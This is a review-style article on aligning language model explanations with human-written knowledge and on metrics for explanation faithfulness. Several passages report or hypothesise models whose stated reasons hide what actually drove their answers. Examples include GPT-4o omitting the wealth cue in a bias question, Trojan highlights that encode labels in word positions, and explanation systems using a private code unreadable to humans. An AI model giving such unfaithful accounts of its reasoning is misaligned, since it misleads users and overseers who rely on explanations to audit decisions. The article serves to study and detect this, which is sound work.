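# Aligning language model explanations with human-written knowledge and its effect on faithfulness

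## Explanations, human knowledge and the difference between plausible and faithful

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to produce text or assign labels to text it receives. It computes its answers using millions or billions of numerical weights, and people cannot readily tell from these weights why it gave one answer rather than another. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence therefore build methods that attach an explanation to each answer. Many of these methods use human-written material. Annotators mark the words that justify an answer, write out reasons or compile facts, and developers then train or prompt a model so that its explanations agree with this material.

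Agreement with human-written knowledge makes explanations easier to understand and accept, but it does not show that they describe how the model works. A model may reach its answer in a way that no annotator had in mind and still produce the annotator's explanation. We therefore need to ask of every method that ties explanations to human-written knowledge whether it changed what the model computes or only the explanation.

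### Forms of explanation and of human knowledge

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected explanations for natural language inference. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels their relation as entailment (the premise makes the hypothesis true), contradiction or neutral. One example pairs the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" with the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed," for which the correct label is contradiction.

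An attribution method explains a model's answer by scoring each input word for its influence on the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) represents the scores for an input of *n* words as a list **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ), where each aᵢ is a real number. One way to get the scores is to delete each word in turn and record how much the output changes. For the stick example, a method might give high scores to "stick" and "empty-handed" and scores near zero to "dressed" and "black". These scores don't show that the contradiction depends on "stick" and "empty-handed" together. Some methods therefore score pairs, where aᵢⱼ is what words *i* and *j* contribute together.

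A highlight omits the scores and keeps only a selection of the words, here perhaps "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". A free-text explanation can add information that is not in the input. For this pair, the annotator wrote "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", but neither the premise nor the hypothesis states that holding involves hands. A chain of facts states such links explicitly: whoever holds a stick has something in the hand; whoever has something in the hand is not empty-handed; so the adult is not empty-handed.

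Explanations also differ in when they are produced. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) distinguishes built-in explanations, produced along with the model's prediction, from post-hoc explanations, produced after it. In the strict sense that matters here, an explanation is post-hoc if the step that produces it can no longer change the answer.

People supply material in each of these forms. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human-written explanations and divides them into highlights, free text and structured explanations such as fact chains. According to the review, developers use these datasets as extra training material for the task, as examples from which a model learns to explain itself, and as a standard for judging models' explanations. Other human-written knowledge includes collections of general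 facts, knowledge graphs (facts stored as pairs of entities joined by a named relation) and advice on how a model should behave.

The e-SNLI annotators saw each pair of sentences together with the correct label, marked the words they considered essential, and then wrote a sentence that reused at least half of those words. No model took part, so their explanations describe why a label such as "contradiction" is right for a pair, not why a later model chose it. They are also not a reliable record of how a person would have arrived at the label. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points to psychological work in which people gave convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

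### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had often run together. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, quotes a definition by Camburu that adds a useful warning: a correct argument for the answer is not yet a faithful explanation, since the argument holds whatever the model did. (Some papers on knowledge graphs use "faithful" for an explanation that the graph supports. "Grounded" is the better word for that, as a model can cite a fact without having used it.)

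An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Camburu and colleagues note that certain hypothesis words in their source data, such as "nobody" and "sleeping", appear mostly in examples labelled as contradictions. A model can learn to rely on such words and ignore the premise. For example, two models could both label the stick example a contradiction, one by comparing the premise with the hypothesis and the other by reacting only to "empty-handed".

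| Explanation | How the model reached "contradiction" | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a stick uses the hands, so the adult is not empty-handed. | It compared the stick with "empty-handed". | Yes | Yes |
| Holding a stick uses the hands, so the adult is not empty-handed. | It reacted to "empty-handed" and ignored the premise. | Yes | No |
| Hypotheses with "empty-handed" are usually contradictions. | It reacted to "empty-handed" and ignored the premise. | No | Yes |
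| The adult is dressed in black. | It compared the stick with "empty-handed". | No | No |

The top two rows contain the same sentence, so a reader could not tell from the wording which of the two models produced it. Comparing it with the annotator's explanation would not help, because it would match equally well in both cases. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation fits the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude correct labels from the evaluation, because a wrong answer needs explaining as much as a right one, and its faithful explanation may well be a bad argument. Tests of faithfulness have to intervene on the model or its input instead.

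An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, because those explanations appear only when the model is right. Yet every explanation misstates which words mattered to the model.

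More recent methods allow the same mismatch. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component describes a model's internal activity in words and another reconstructs the activity from that description. A report that the model is about to soften bad news sounds very plausible but may be unfaithful. The opposite failure occurs when the two components use a private code in which each word stands for some direction in the model's internal space. The text then represents the activity perfectly, but no human can read it.

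How much it matters that a plausible explanation is unfaithful depends on how the reader uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg give a harmful example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Lyu and colleagues add that an unfaithful explanation can hide a model's reliance on race or gender. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the explanations language models give for their own answers can still serve as arguments that a person weighs on their merits. A doctor can check the evidence offered for a diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it. That seems right, but only for readers who can check the evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical language may convince a layperson of a flawed explanation that a doctor would question, and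 that annotators with different backgrounds explain the same hate-speech label differently. Because plausibility depends on the reader, a single human reference explanation is a rough measure of it.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, so the "yes" and "no" in the table mark the ends of a scale. An explanation is far simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a critic can therefore refute almost any method with a counterexample, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

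### When a faithful highlight misleads

One way to get faithful explanations is to build them into the model. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other, and a second paper, by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, works out what can go wrong. Its case study is the select-predict model, which has two parts. A selector mₛ reads the input *x* and outputs a highlight *h*, a string of ones and zeros that keeps some words and blanks out the rest. A predictor mₚ then receives only the kept words, written *h* ⊙ *x*, so that the answer is

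m(x) = mₚ(mₛ(x) ⊙ x).

Researchers generally accept a select-predict model's highlight as faithful, since the predictor provably received no other words. But readers may also infer why the model selected those words. They may take the highlight as a summary, supposing that the model picked out the important parts before it had an answer and then based its answer on them. Or they may take it as evidence, supposing that the model already had an answer and marked the words that support it. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term social attribution for the intentions that people read into a process, and causal attribution for the steps that actually produced the decision. The select-predict design fixes only the order of the steps and guarantees neither interpretation.

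One of two failures that show the gap is what the paper calls a Trojan explanation. The selector works out the answer and encodes it in the pattern of the highlight, for instance by keeping words near the start of the text for one label and near the end for another. The predictor then needs only the position of the words, so a reader who studies the words themselves won't see what the predictor relied on, even though they were its whole input.

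The other failure, the dominant selector, matters directly for training with human highlights. For example, a reviewer might find a film about the history of Iran interesting but be "disappointed" that it is so short. The model labels the review negative because "Iran" went with negative reviews in its training data, and changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the label. People rarely cite such a reason, and developers have trained the selector to imitate human highlights, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor instead. On its own, "disappointed" is a weaker clue than "Iran", since it also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". But this selector passes it on only after deciding on a negative label because of "Iran", which makes the two words equally informative to the predictor. The highlight is plausible, and faithful in the accepted sense, but it misleads the reader about what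 caused the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that making highlights more plausible does not solve the problem. They regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue because the reader wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it. They instead propose a predict-select-verify model with a weaker guarantee. The predictor answers from the full text, the selector then picks words, and a check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The highlight then counts only as evidence for the answer. This guarantee holds, but it is narrow, because words that suffice for an answer need not be the words that produced it when the predictor had the full text. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) later generalised the point by arguing that an explanation's success depends on what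 the reader understands from it as well as on what it contains.

### Two meanings of "compositional explanation"

A compositional explanation is one that people or models build from several simpler statements. The literature uses the term for two rather different things.

*Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats an explanation as advice to a model. An annotator looks at the word scores behind a model's answer and describes what is wrong with them. For example, the model labelled the sentence "They prove more distressing than attractive" positive and gave "distressing" a low score. The annotator's explanation makes several assertions: X is "distressing", Y is "than" and Z is "attractive"; X is negative and Z is positive; X comes immediately before Y, and Y immediately before Z. The annotator then adds the label "negative" and advises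 raising the score of X. The assertions describe the pattern precisely enough for software to look for it in other sentences.

*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines a compositional explanation as two or more facts that together describe why an answer is correct. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) arranges such facts in a tree. Its leaves are known facts, and each step combines some facts into a conclusion, until the last step reaches the question and its answer. For example, one step combines the facts that light reflects off a reflective object and that a mirror is a reflective object to conclude that light reflects off a mirror.

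Advice of Yao's kind concerns a particular model and travels from a person to that model. An entailment tree concerns the world and travels from a system to a reader. It also starts from a given question and answer, so a perfectly valid tree may have had no part in choosing the answer. (Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, use the phrase in yet another, unrelated way, for logical combinations of concepts that describe when a single unit in a network becomes active.)

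### Where alignment can act

Human-written knowledge can shape the model's computation during training, the intermediate information the model must use to reach its answer, or the wording of the explanation. The conditions for raising faithfulness are different in each case.

Explanation regularisation works on the computation. Developers add a penalty to the training objective for any difference between the model's word scores and the scores that people want. Yao and colleagues minimise

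L = L′ + α(L_attr + L_inter),

where L′ is the ordinary loss for wrong labels, L_attr and L_inter penalise word scores and interaction scores that depart from the annotators' advice, and α sets the weight of the penalties. Because the training changes the model's weights, it can make a human explanation come true. If the model that ignored the premise learns to use "holds a stick", the annotator's sentence moves from the second row of the table to the first. For this to happen the scores must track real influence, and go on doing so under the pressure of training. Otherwise the model can satisfy the penalty with better-looking scores while its answer still depends on "empty-handed" alone. Success may also leave faithfulness where it was. If the scores had already exposed the shortcut accurately, then the training has replaced a faithful but implausible explanation with one that is both, and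 the gain lies in the model's behaviour.

A different approach makes the answer pass through the explanation. In the explain-then-predict design of Camburu and colleagues, one network writes an explanation *z* from the input *x*, and another predicts the label ŷ from the explanation alone:

z ~ p(z | x), ŷ ~ p(ŷ | z).

Ambsdorf notes that this ties the label to the explanation by design. In Sun's more general formula, ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, z), the second step also sees the input, so the answer can bypass the explanation. Similarly, when developers add written facts to a model's input, the model does not have to use them. An explanation is therefore faithful only if the model cannot bypass it and the answer depends on what the explanation means to its reader. The second condition is harder to meet, for the reasons that select-predict models illustrate. Camburu and colleagues remark that the wording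 of an explanation in their data usually gives away its label. A predictor could learn to rely on that wording without using any facts about sticks or hands.

The remaining possibility is to work on the wording only. The model predicts a label, and a generator trained on human explanations then writes a justification for it:

ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), z ~ p(z | x, ŷ).

Training only the explanation generator cannot change the model's answer. If the generator and the answer predictor share layers, as they do in one of Camburu and colleagues' models, a joint training loss can also change how the model computes the answer, but the label and the explanation still need not depend on the same features. To become more faithful, the generator would need access to whatever drove the answer and a training signal that rewards describing it accurately. Human explanations don't provide that signal, because the target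 sentence about the stick and the hands is the same whether a model compares the two sentences or ignores the premise.

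## How faithfulness is measured

Researchers cannot read a model's reasons directly from its weights, so they work out what should happen if an explanation is accurate and test whether it does. Every measure of faithfulness is a proxy of this kind, and its reliability depends on whether that expectation is sound.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that such tests may measure. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it describes the factors behind the answer, and causal faithfulness if the answer also depends on the text of the explanation. A post-hoc explanation cannot have causal faithfulness, but it may describe the right factors. Most of the tests below concern explanatory faithfulness.

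### Removing the highlighted words

If the highlighted words produced the answer, the model should lose confidence without them and keep its confidence when it sees nothing else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, turned this expectation into two scores. For an input *x*, the label *y* that the model predicts for it, and a highlight *h*:

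comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without h)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | h only)

Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 for the stick example, and the highlight consists of "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Without those words the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only those words it is 0.82, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. Comprehensiveness should be high, but sufficiency, despite its name, should be low because it measures how far the probability falls when the model is given only the highlight. Comprehensiveness is negative if removing the words that supposedly drove the answer raises the probability.

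Attribution methods give every word a score, so evaluators must choose how many top-scoring words count as the highlight. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many words as human highlights contain on average in that dataset, or average the result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also score random highlights, because deleting any words may affect a model's output. On e-SNLI, random highlights had an average comprehensiveness of 0.081. Highlights from attention weights (numbers inside the network that control how strongly it mixes information from each word) scored only slightly higher, at 0.105. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input, scored 0.437. LIME has an advantage on this test because it finds important words in much the same way as the test checks them.

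The flip rate is a coarser version of the same idea:

flip rate = (predictions that change when the named words are masked or edited) / (predictions tested)

In the stick example, masking the highlight flips the prediction if most of the remaining probability moves to "neutral". A fall in the original label's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 would not count as a flip. The flip rate depends on the model as well as the explanation, and it will be near zero for a model that always predicts one label.

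All of these scores evaluate the highlighted words together, so they can miss irrelevant words in a human highlight. For the model that reacts only to "empty-handed", deleting both "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" lowers confidence about as much as deleting "empty-handed" alone. The annotator's highlight therefore scores well even though the model didn't use half of it. The opposite error occurs when a text contains two clues and either is enough for the prediction. Deleting only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so a word that contributed looks irrelevant.

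A more basic objection is that removing words makes the input look strange, so the model may lose confidence for that reason, regardless of how much it relied on the missing words. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can distort the scores. They wrapped an ordinary classifier with a detector that recognises whether a text is complete, only a highlight, or what remains after the highlight is removed. The wrapper passes complete texts to the classifier as usual, but for a remainder it sets the probability of the original label to zero.

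On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlights for complete reviews. Random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME scored 0.38 without it. A training procedure that includes masked sentences could have a similar effect by accident. The model would learn how to behave on fragments, and its scores would rise without any change in how it processes whole sentences.

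Hsia and colleagues discuss two ways to make masked inputs less unfamiliar to the model and find neither fully convincing. One is to retrain the model on masked texts before testing it, but the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. The other is to include randomly masked copies in the original training data. This makes masked inputs familiar, but it does not establish that the model's behaviour on fragments explains its behaviour on complete texts.

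### Inserting words and checking the explanation

A free-text explanation can contain words that are not in the input, so there are often no specific input words to delete when testing it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, add words instead. They search for an insertion that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation of the new answer mentions any inserted word. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing with a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral". When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction" and explained, "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

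The researchers applied the test to versions of T5, a small language model, that they had trained on human explanations. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, as well as text generated by a second model trained for the purpose. Depending on how they had trained T5, they found failures for up to 37% of test inputs in e-SNLI and, in two commonsense datasets, up to 52% (ComVE) and 59% (CoS-E). These figures are not estimates of how many explanations are unfaithful, because a longer search would find more failures and the test covers only explanations of answers that an insertion has changed. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's reliance to another part of the sentence. The researchers suspect this is rare but did not test it.

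They also compared four designs, which differed in whether one network or two produced the label and the explanation, and in whether the explanation generator received the label. No design was consistently more faithful than the others. Camburu and colleagues had expected that separate networks, with the explanation written first, might do better.

Atanasova and colleagues' other test builds a new input out of the explanation. The model labelled one pair neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", and the model now answered "entailment". This test found failures for up to 40% of ComVE inputs. However, it assumes that a faithful explanation contains enough information to reproduce the answer, and human-written explanations do not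 always contain that much. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained a model to answer CoS-E questions from only the answer choices and the human explanation. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 81% for a model that also saw the question. An answer may therefore change in Atanasova and colleagues' test only because the explanation leaves out some context.

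Siegel and colleagues (the 2024 paper) found two flaws in the insertion test. A model could pass it every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since it would then never omit an inserted word. The test also counts an insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% as decisive, but ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%. To correct the second flaw, they measure an insertion's impact by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

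TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over all labels y.

To correct the first, they calculate the correlation between impact and mention across many insertions:

CCT = corr(TVDᵢ, mᵢ),

where mᵢ is 1 if the explanation mentions insertion *i* and 0 if it does not. CCT stands for correlational counterfactual test. A score of 0 means that a mention carries no information about impact, and copying the input no longer helps.

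*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a follow-up by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), gives two examples of the calculation. For a sentence pair about a teacher on a museum trip, a model gave "neutral" a probability of almost 100%. After the researchers inserted "exultantly", it gave neutral 2.8% and contradiction 97.2%. The distance is ½(0.972 + 0.972), or about 0.97, and the explanation mentioned the word. In another pair, inserting "greyish" before "building" moved the model from 99.8% neutral to 93.8% entailment, a distance of 0.94. No annotator would have guessed that the building's colour mattered, and the explanation did not mention it. It said only that the man was sweeping the ground, which implied that he was outdoors.

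The correction changes how faithful imitations of human explanations appear to be. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers showed Llama 2 models 20 examples with human explanations and had them continue in the same style. With the largest model, explanations for ECQA, another commonsense dataset, omitted a decisive word in only 24% of cases, compared with 29% for e-SNLI, but the correlation was 0.08 for ECQA and 0.41 for e-SNLI. Human explanations in ECQA are long, and the model's imitations repeated much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words had affected the answer.

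The 2025 follow-up covered 75 models and replaced the probabilities with a record of whether the predicted label changed. The correlation computed from this cruder measure accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT across settings, while the original insertion test accounted for 9%. The CCT's improvement over the insertion test thus came mainly from comparing words that mattered with words that did not, and much less from using probabilities.

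When few insertions change the answer, correlations penalise unnecessary mentions more heavily than omissions, so a wordy model can look less faithful than a terse one even if its explanations identify the influential words at least as well. The follow-up therefore proposes F-AUROC. The researchers ask a model for both concise and comprehensive explanations and, for each style, record how often it mentions words that changed the answer and how often it mentions words that did not. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about which words changed the answer and 1 if they separate the two groups perfectly. Larger models within a family were more faithful on all of these measures.

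### Necessary conditions and self-consistency

Wiegreffe and colleagues studied T5 models that produce a label and an explanation together. They proposed two conditions that must hold if the label and explanation have a common origin.

Robustness equivalence means that the label and the explanation withstand disturbance to a similar degree. The researchers added random noise of increasing variance to the numbers that represent the input words. They counted how many labels flipped and measured how much the explanation still helped a separate model find the correct answer. For one version of CoS-E, labels and explanations both held up to a variance of 15 and collapsed at 20. Noise changed the model's output for a question about what people are trying to do when eating a hamburger with friends from "have fun" with a sensible explanation to "a hamburger is a hamburger".

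Feature importance agreement means the words that matter for the label also matter for the explanation. To test it, the researchers used gradients, which show how strongly a small change to each input word would affect an output. They ranked the words by their importance for the label, masked the top 10%, 20% or 30%, retrained the model, and checked whether its explanations got worse than after random masking. They then did the reverse, masking the words that mattered for the explanation and measuring label accuracy. The models passed both tests on all the datasets.

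Wiegreffe and colleagues stress that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A pass proves little, because two separate computations that read the same sentence would both fail once noise made it unreadable. The label and the explanation can also depend on the same words without coming from the same reasoning. Our model that reacts only to "empty-handed" could reproduce the annotator's sentence about sticks and hands, and masking "empty-handed" would damage both its label and its explanation. The model could therefore pass even though its explanation describes a comparison it never made. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that the study set only loose thresholds for how similar the two outputs had to be.

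Parcalabescu and Frank mainly argue that nearly all tests of free-text explanations measure self-consistency, because they compare one output of a model with another. A faithful model should be self-consistent, but passing such a test doesn't establish faithfulness, because separate internal processes could produce answers and explanations that happen to fit together. They propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that takes somewhat more account of the model's processing, though they classify it as a test of self-consistency too. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer by adding the word to many different subsets of the other input words and averaging the change in the output. It estimates the input words' contributions to each word of the explanation in the same way, combines those results, and measures how closely they match the contributions to the answer.

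The objection holds for explanations that pass the test, but it is weaker for those that fail. If inserting "greyish" reverses an answer and the explanation gives no hint of it, the explanation omits something that affected the answer, whatever happened inside the network.

### Comparing cited concepts with influential ones

Inserting single adjectives is a narrow way to probe a model, since people usually explain decisions using broader concepts such as age, symptoms or experience. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whole concepts. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70% of trials, but none of its explanations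 mentioned gender.

The full method has several steps. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed. The tested model answers each version 50 times. The causal effect (CE) of a concept C is the average difference between the answers to the changed and original questions:

CE(x, C) = average over changed values c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with c′) ‖ P(Y | x) ),

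where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations, over all versions of the question, that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is then the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. Since a single question has few concepts, a statistical model pools information from the whole dataset to steady the estimates.

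One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model must say who is "generally incompetent" or choose "undetermined". Matton and colleagues report these effects:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
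| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The men's wealth affected GPT-4o's answer most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited the men's actions, which hardly affected the answer. GPT-4o nearly always chose "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. Removing the references to wealth left the question just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o then often picked the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training had led the model to avoid judgements about social groups, and that its explanation concealed this.

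On 30 questions from this social bias task, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. These samples are too small to rank the models. On the bias task, the 90% intervals run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. The individual cases are more informative. On a question about a patient with signs of an eating disorder, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answer, and almost always cited vital signs, which had much less effect. Any errors GPT-4o makes in rewriting the questions can also distort the results, and the method works less well for concepts that tend to occur together.

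### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what a reader could do with an accurate explanation. Someone who knows a model's criteria should be better at predicting its answers to similar questions. Their February 2026 study gives a second model, the predictor, a question, the tested model's answer and a related question. The predictor guesses how the tested model will answer the related question, once with its explanation of the first answer and once without. If A is the predictor's accuracy, then

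normalised simulatability gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without).

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, it achieves 0.06 of the possible 0.20 improvement, so the normalised gain is 30%. If a misleading explanation lowers accuracy, the gain is negative.

The related questions come from real records of, for instance, heart patients, employees or bank customers, and differ from the original in at most two features. This avoids the odd sentences that random insertion can produce. Across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Some of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Qwen3-32B's explanations yielded a normalised gain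 of 36%, but even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78%.

The average also includes some bad failures. In 6% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to have a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

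An explanation might help a predictor only because it contains sensible reasoning about the task. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations produced a higher normalised gain in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the advantage is small. The substitutes produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the tested model's processing. A model that has learned to write good human-like reasons could therefore do fairly well on this measure if its behaviour mostly follows the usual reasons for the task.

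### How far the measures agree

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested the tests by constructing cases in which they knew which explanation ought to be faithful. They edited a model's knowledge so that, for example, Rihanna was a researcher, and made another version in which she was a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher, and its diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does:

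diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores strictly higher) / (all pairs).

The study compared seven metrics on four tasks and two models, of 7 and 9 billion parameters. Three of the metrics were word insertion, CC-SHAP and a version of simulatability. The other four alter the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or replacing it with dots should change the answer if the model relies on that reasoning, but paraphrasing it should not.

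No metric scored significantly above chance (0.50) in all eight combinations of task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, doing so in five, but it never scored above 0.61. CC-SHAP, applied to explanations given after the answer, scored 0.90 on analogies with one model and 0.35 with the other. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance.

Word insertion scored 0.000 throughout, below the level of guessing, because it gives only a pass or a fail, both explanations in a pair usually get the same result, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced pass-or-fail versions of the reasoning tests with graded ones, the scores rose sharply, in one case from 0.03 to 0.75. The benchmark also depends on whether the edits to the models worked. The probabilities that the edited models assigned to each explanation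 suggested that the edits had often failed on the analogy task, so the scores on that task provide little evidence about the metrics. The results on the other tasks still give no reason to trust any single test.

Comparisons on ordinary models also show that faithfulness tests disagree. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on 11 models and five tasks and got widely differing results for the same models and data. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness metrics to choose self-explanations as examples for a prompt. The metrics often disagreed, and the choice of metric affected which explanations were used and how much they improved the model's answers.

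Measures for word scores agree better, at least with one another. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that process documents as both text and images, reports that five faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency and an averaged removal score, produce strongly correlated rankings of attribution methods. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any of the rest. But metrics that all delete or mask parts of the input can agree because they share a weakness, so their agreement does not answer the objection that masked inputs are unnatural.

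## Training a model so that its attributions match human highlights

In explanation regularisation, developers usually take the target score for each word from human highlights. They penalise the model at every training step for scores that differ from these targets, hoping it will learn to rely on the words people marked.

### The explanation loss

Each training example consists of a text *x*, its correct label *y* and a human highlight *e*. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the training objective as

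L(θ) = L_cls(θ) + λ L_expl(θ),

L_expl(θ) = average of S(E(C_θ, x), e) over the training data.

Here θ stands for the weights of the classifier C_θ. The classification loss L_cls is small when the classifier gives the correct labels high probabilities. E is the attribution method, S measures how far its scores are from the highlight, and λ sets how much that distance counts.

For example, the five-word review "The plot is utterly dull" has the label "negative" and the highlight "utterly dull", which is represented as the list (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). If the word scores are attention weights, which add up to 1, the developers divide the list by the number of highlighted words so that it also adds up to 1.

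| | The | plot | is | utterly | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target from the highlight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model's scores | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If S is the mean absolute error, the explanation loss is 1.20 / 5 = 0.24. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.80, the classification loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22, and with λ = 1 the total is 0.46. Suppose training changes the scores to (0.02, 0.06, 0.02, 0.40, 0.50). The explanation loss falls to 0.04 and the total to 0.26, even if the probability of "negative" stays at 0.80. The total falls whenever the scores improve, regardless of the cause.

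Other distances are stricter or more lenient. The order loss requires only that every highlighted word score higher than every other word. Scores of (0.15, 0.20, 0.15, 0.24, 0.26) satisfy it, although their mean absolute error is 0.20.

Training adjusts weights by following gradients, so the attribution method must be differentiable and fast enough to run at every step. Common choices are the attention weights in the model's top layer and input × gradient, which multiplies the numbers that represent a word by the gradient of the output with respect to them. Once trained, the model classifies new texts without highlights.

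### Gains on unfamiliar data

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested whether this training helps models on data unlike their training data. They trained the language model BigBird on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), combining three attribution methods with six distance measures and running each combination three times. None of the 18 combinations significantly raised accuracy on further SST reviews, but many did on other kinds of review. With top-layer attention as the attribution method and mean absolute error as the distance measure, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.2% on Amazon products, from 92.1% to 94.8% on Yelp, and from 89.8% to 96.2% on long film reviews.

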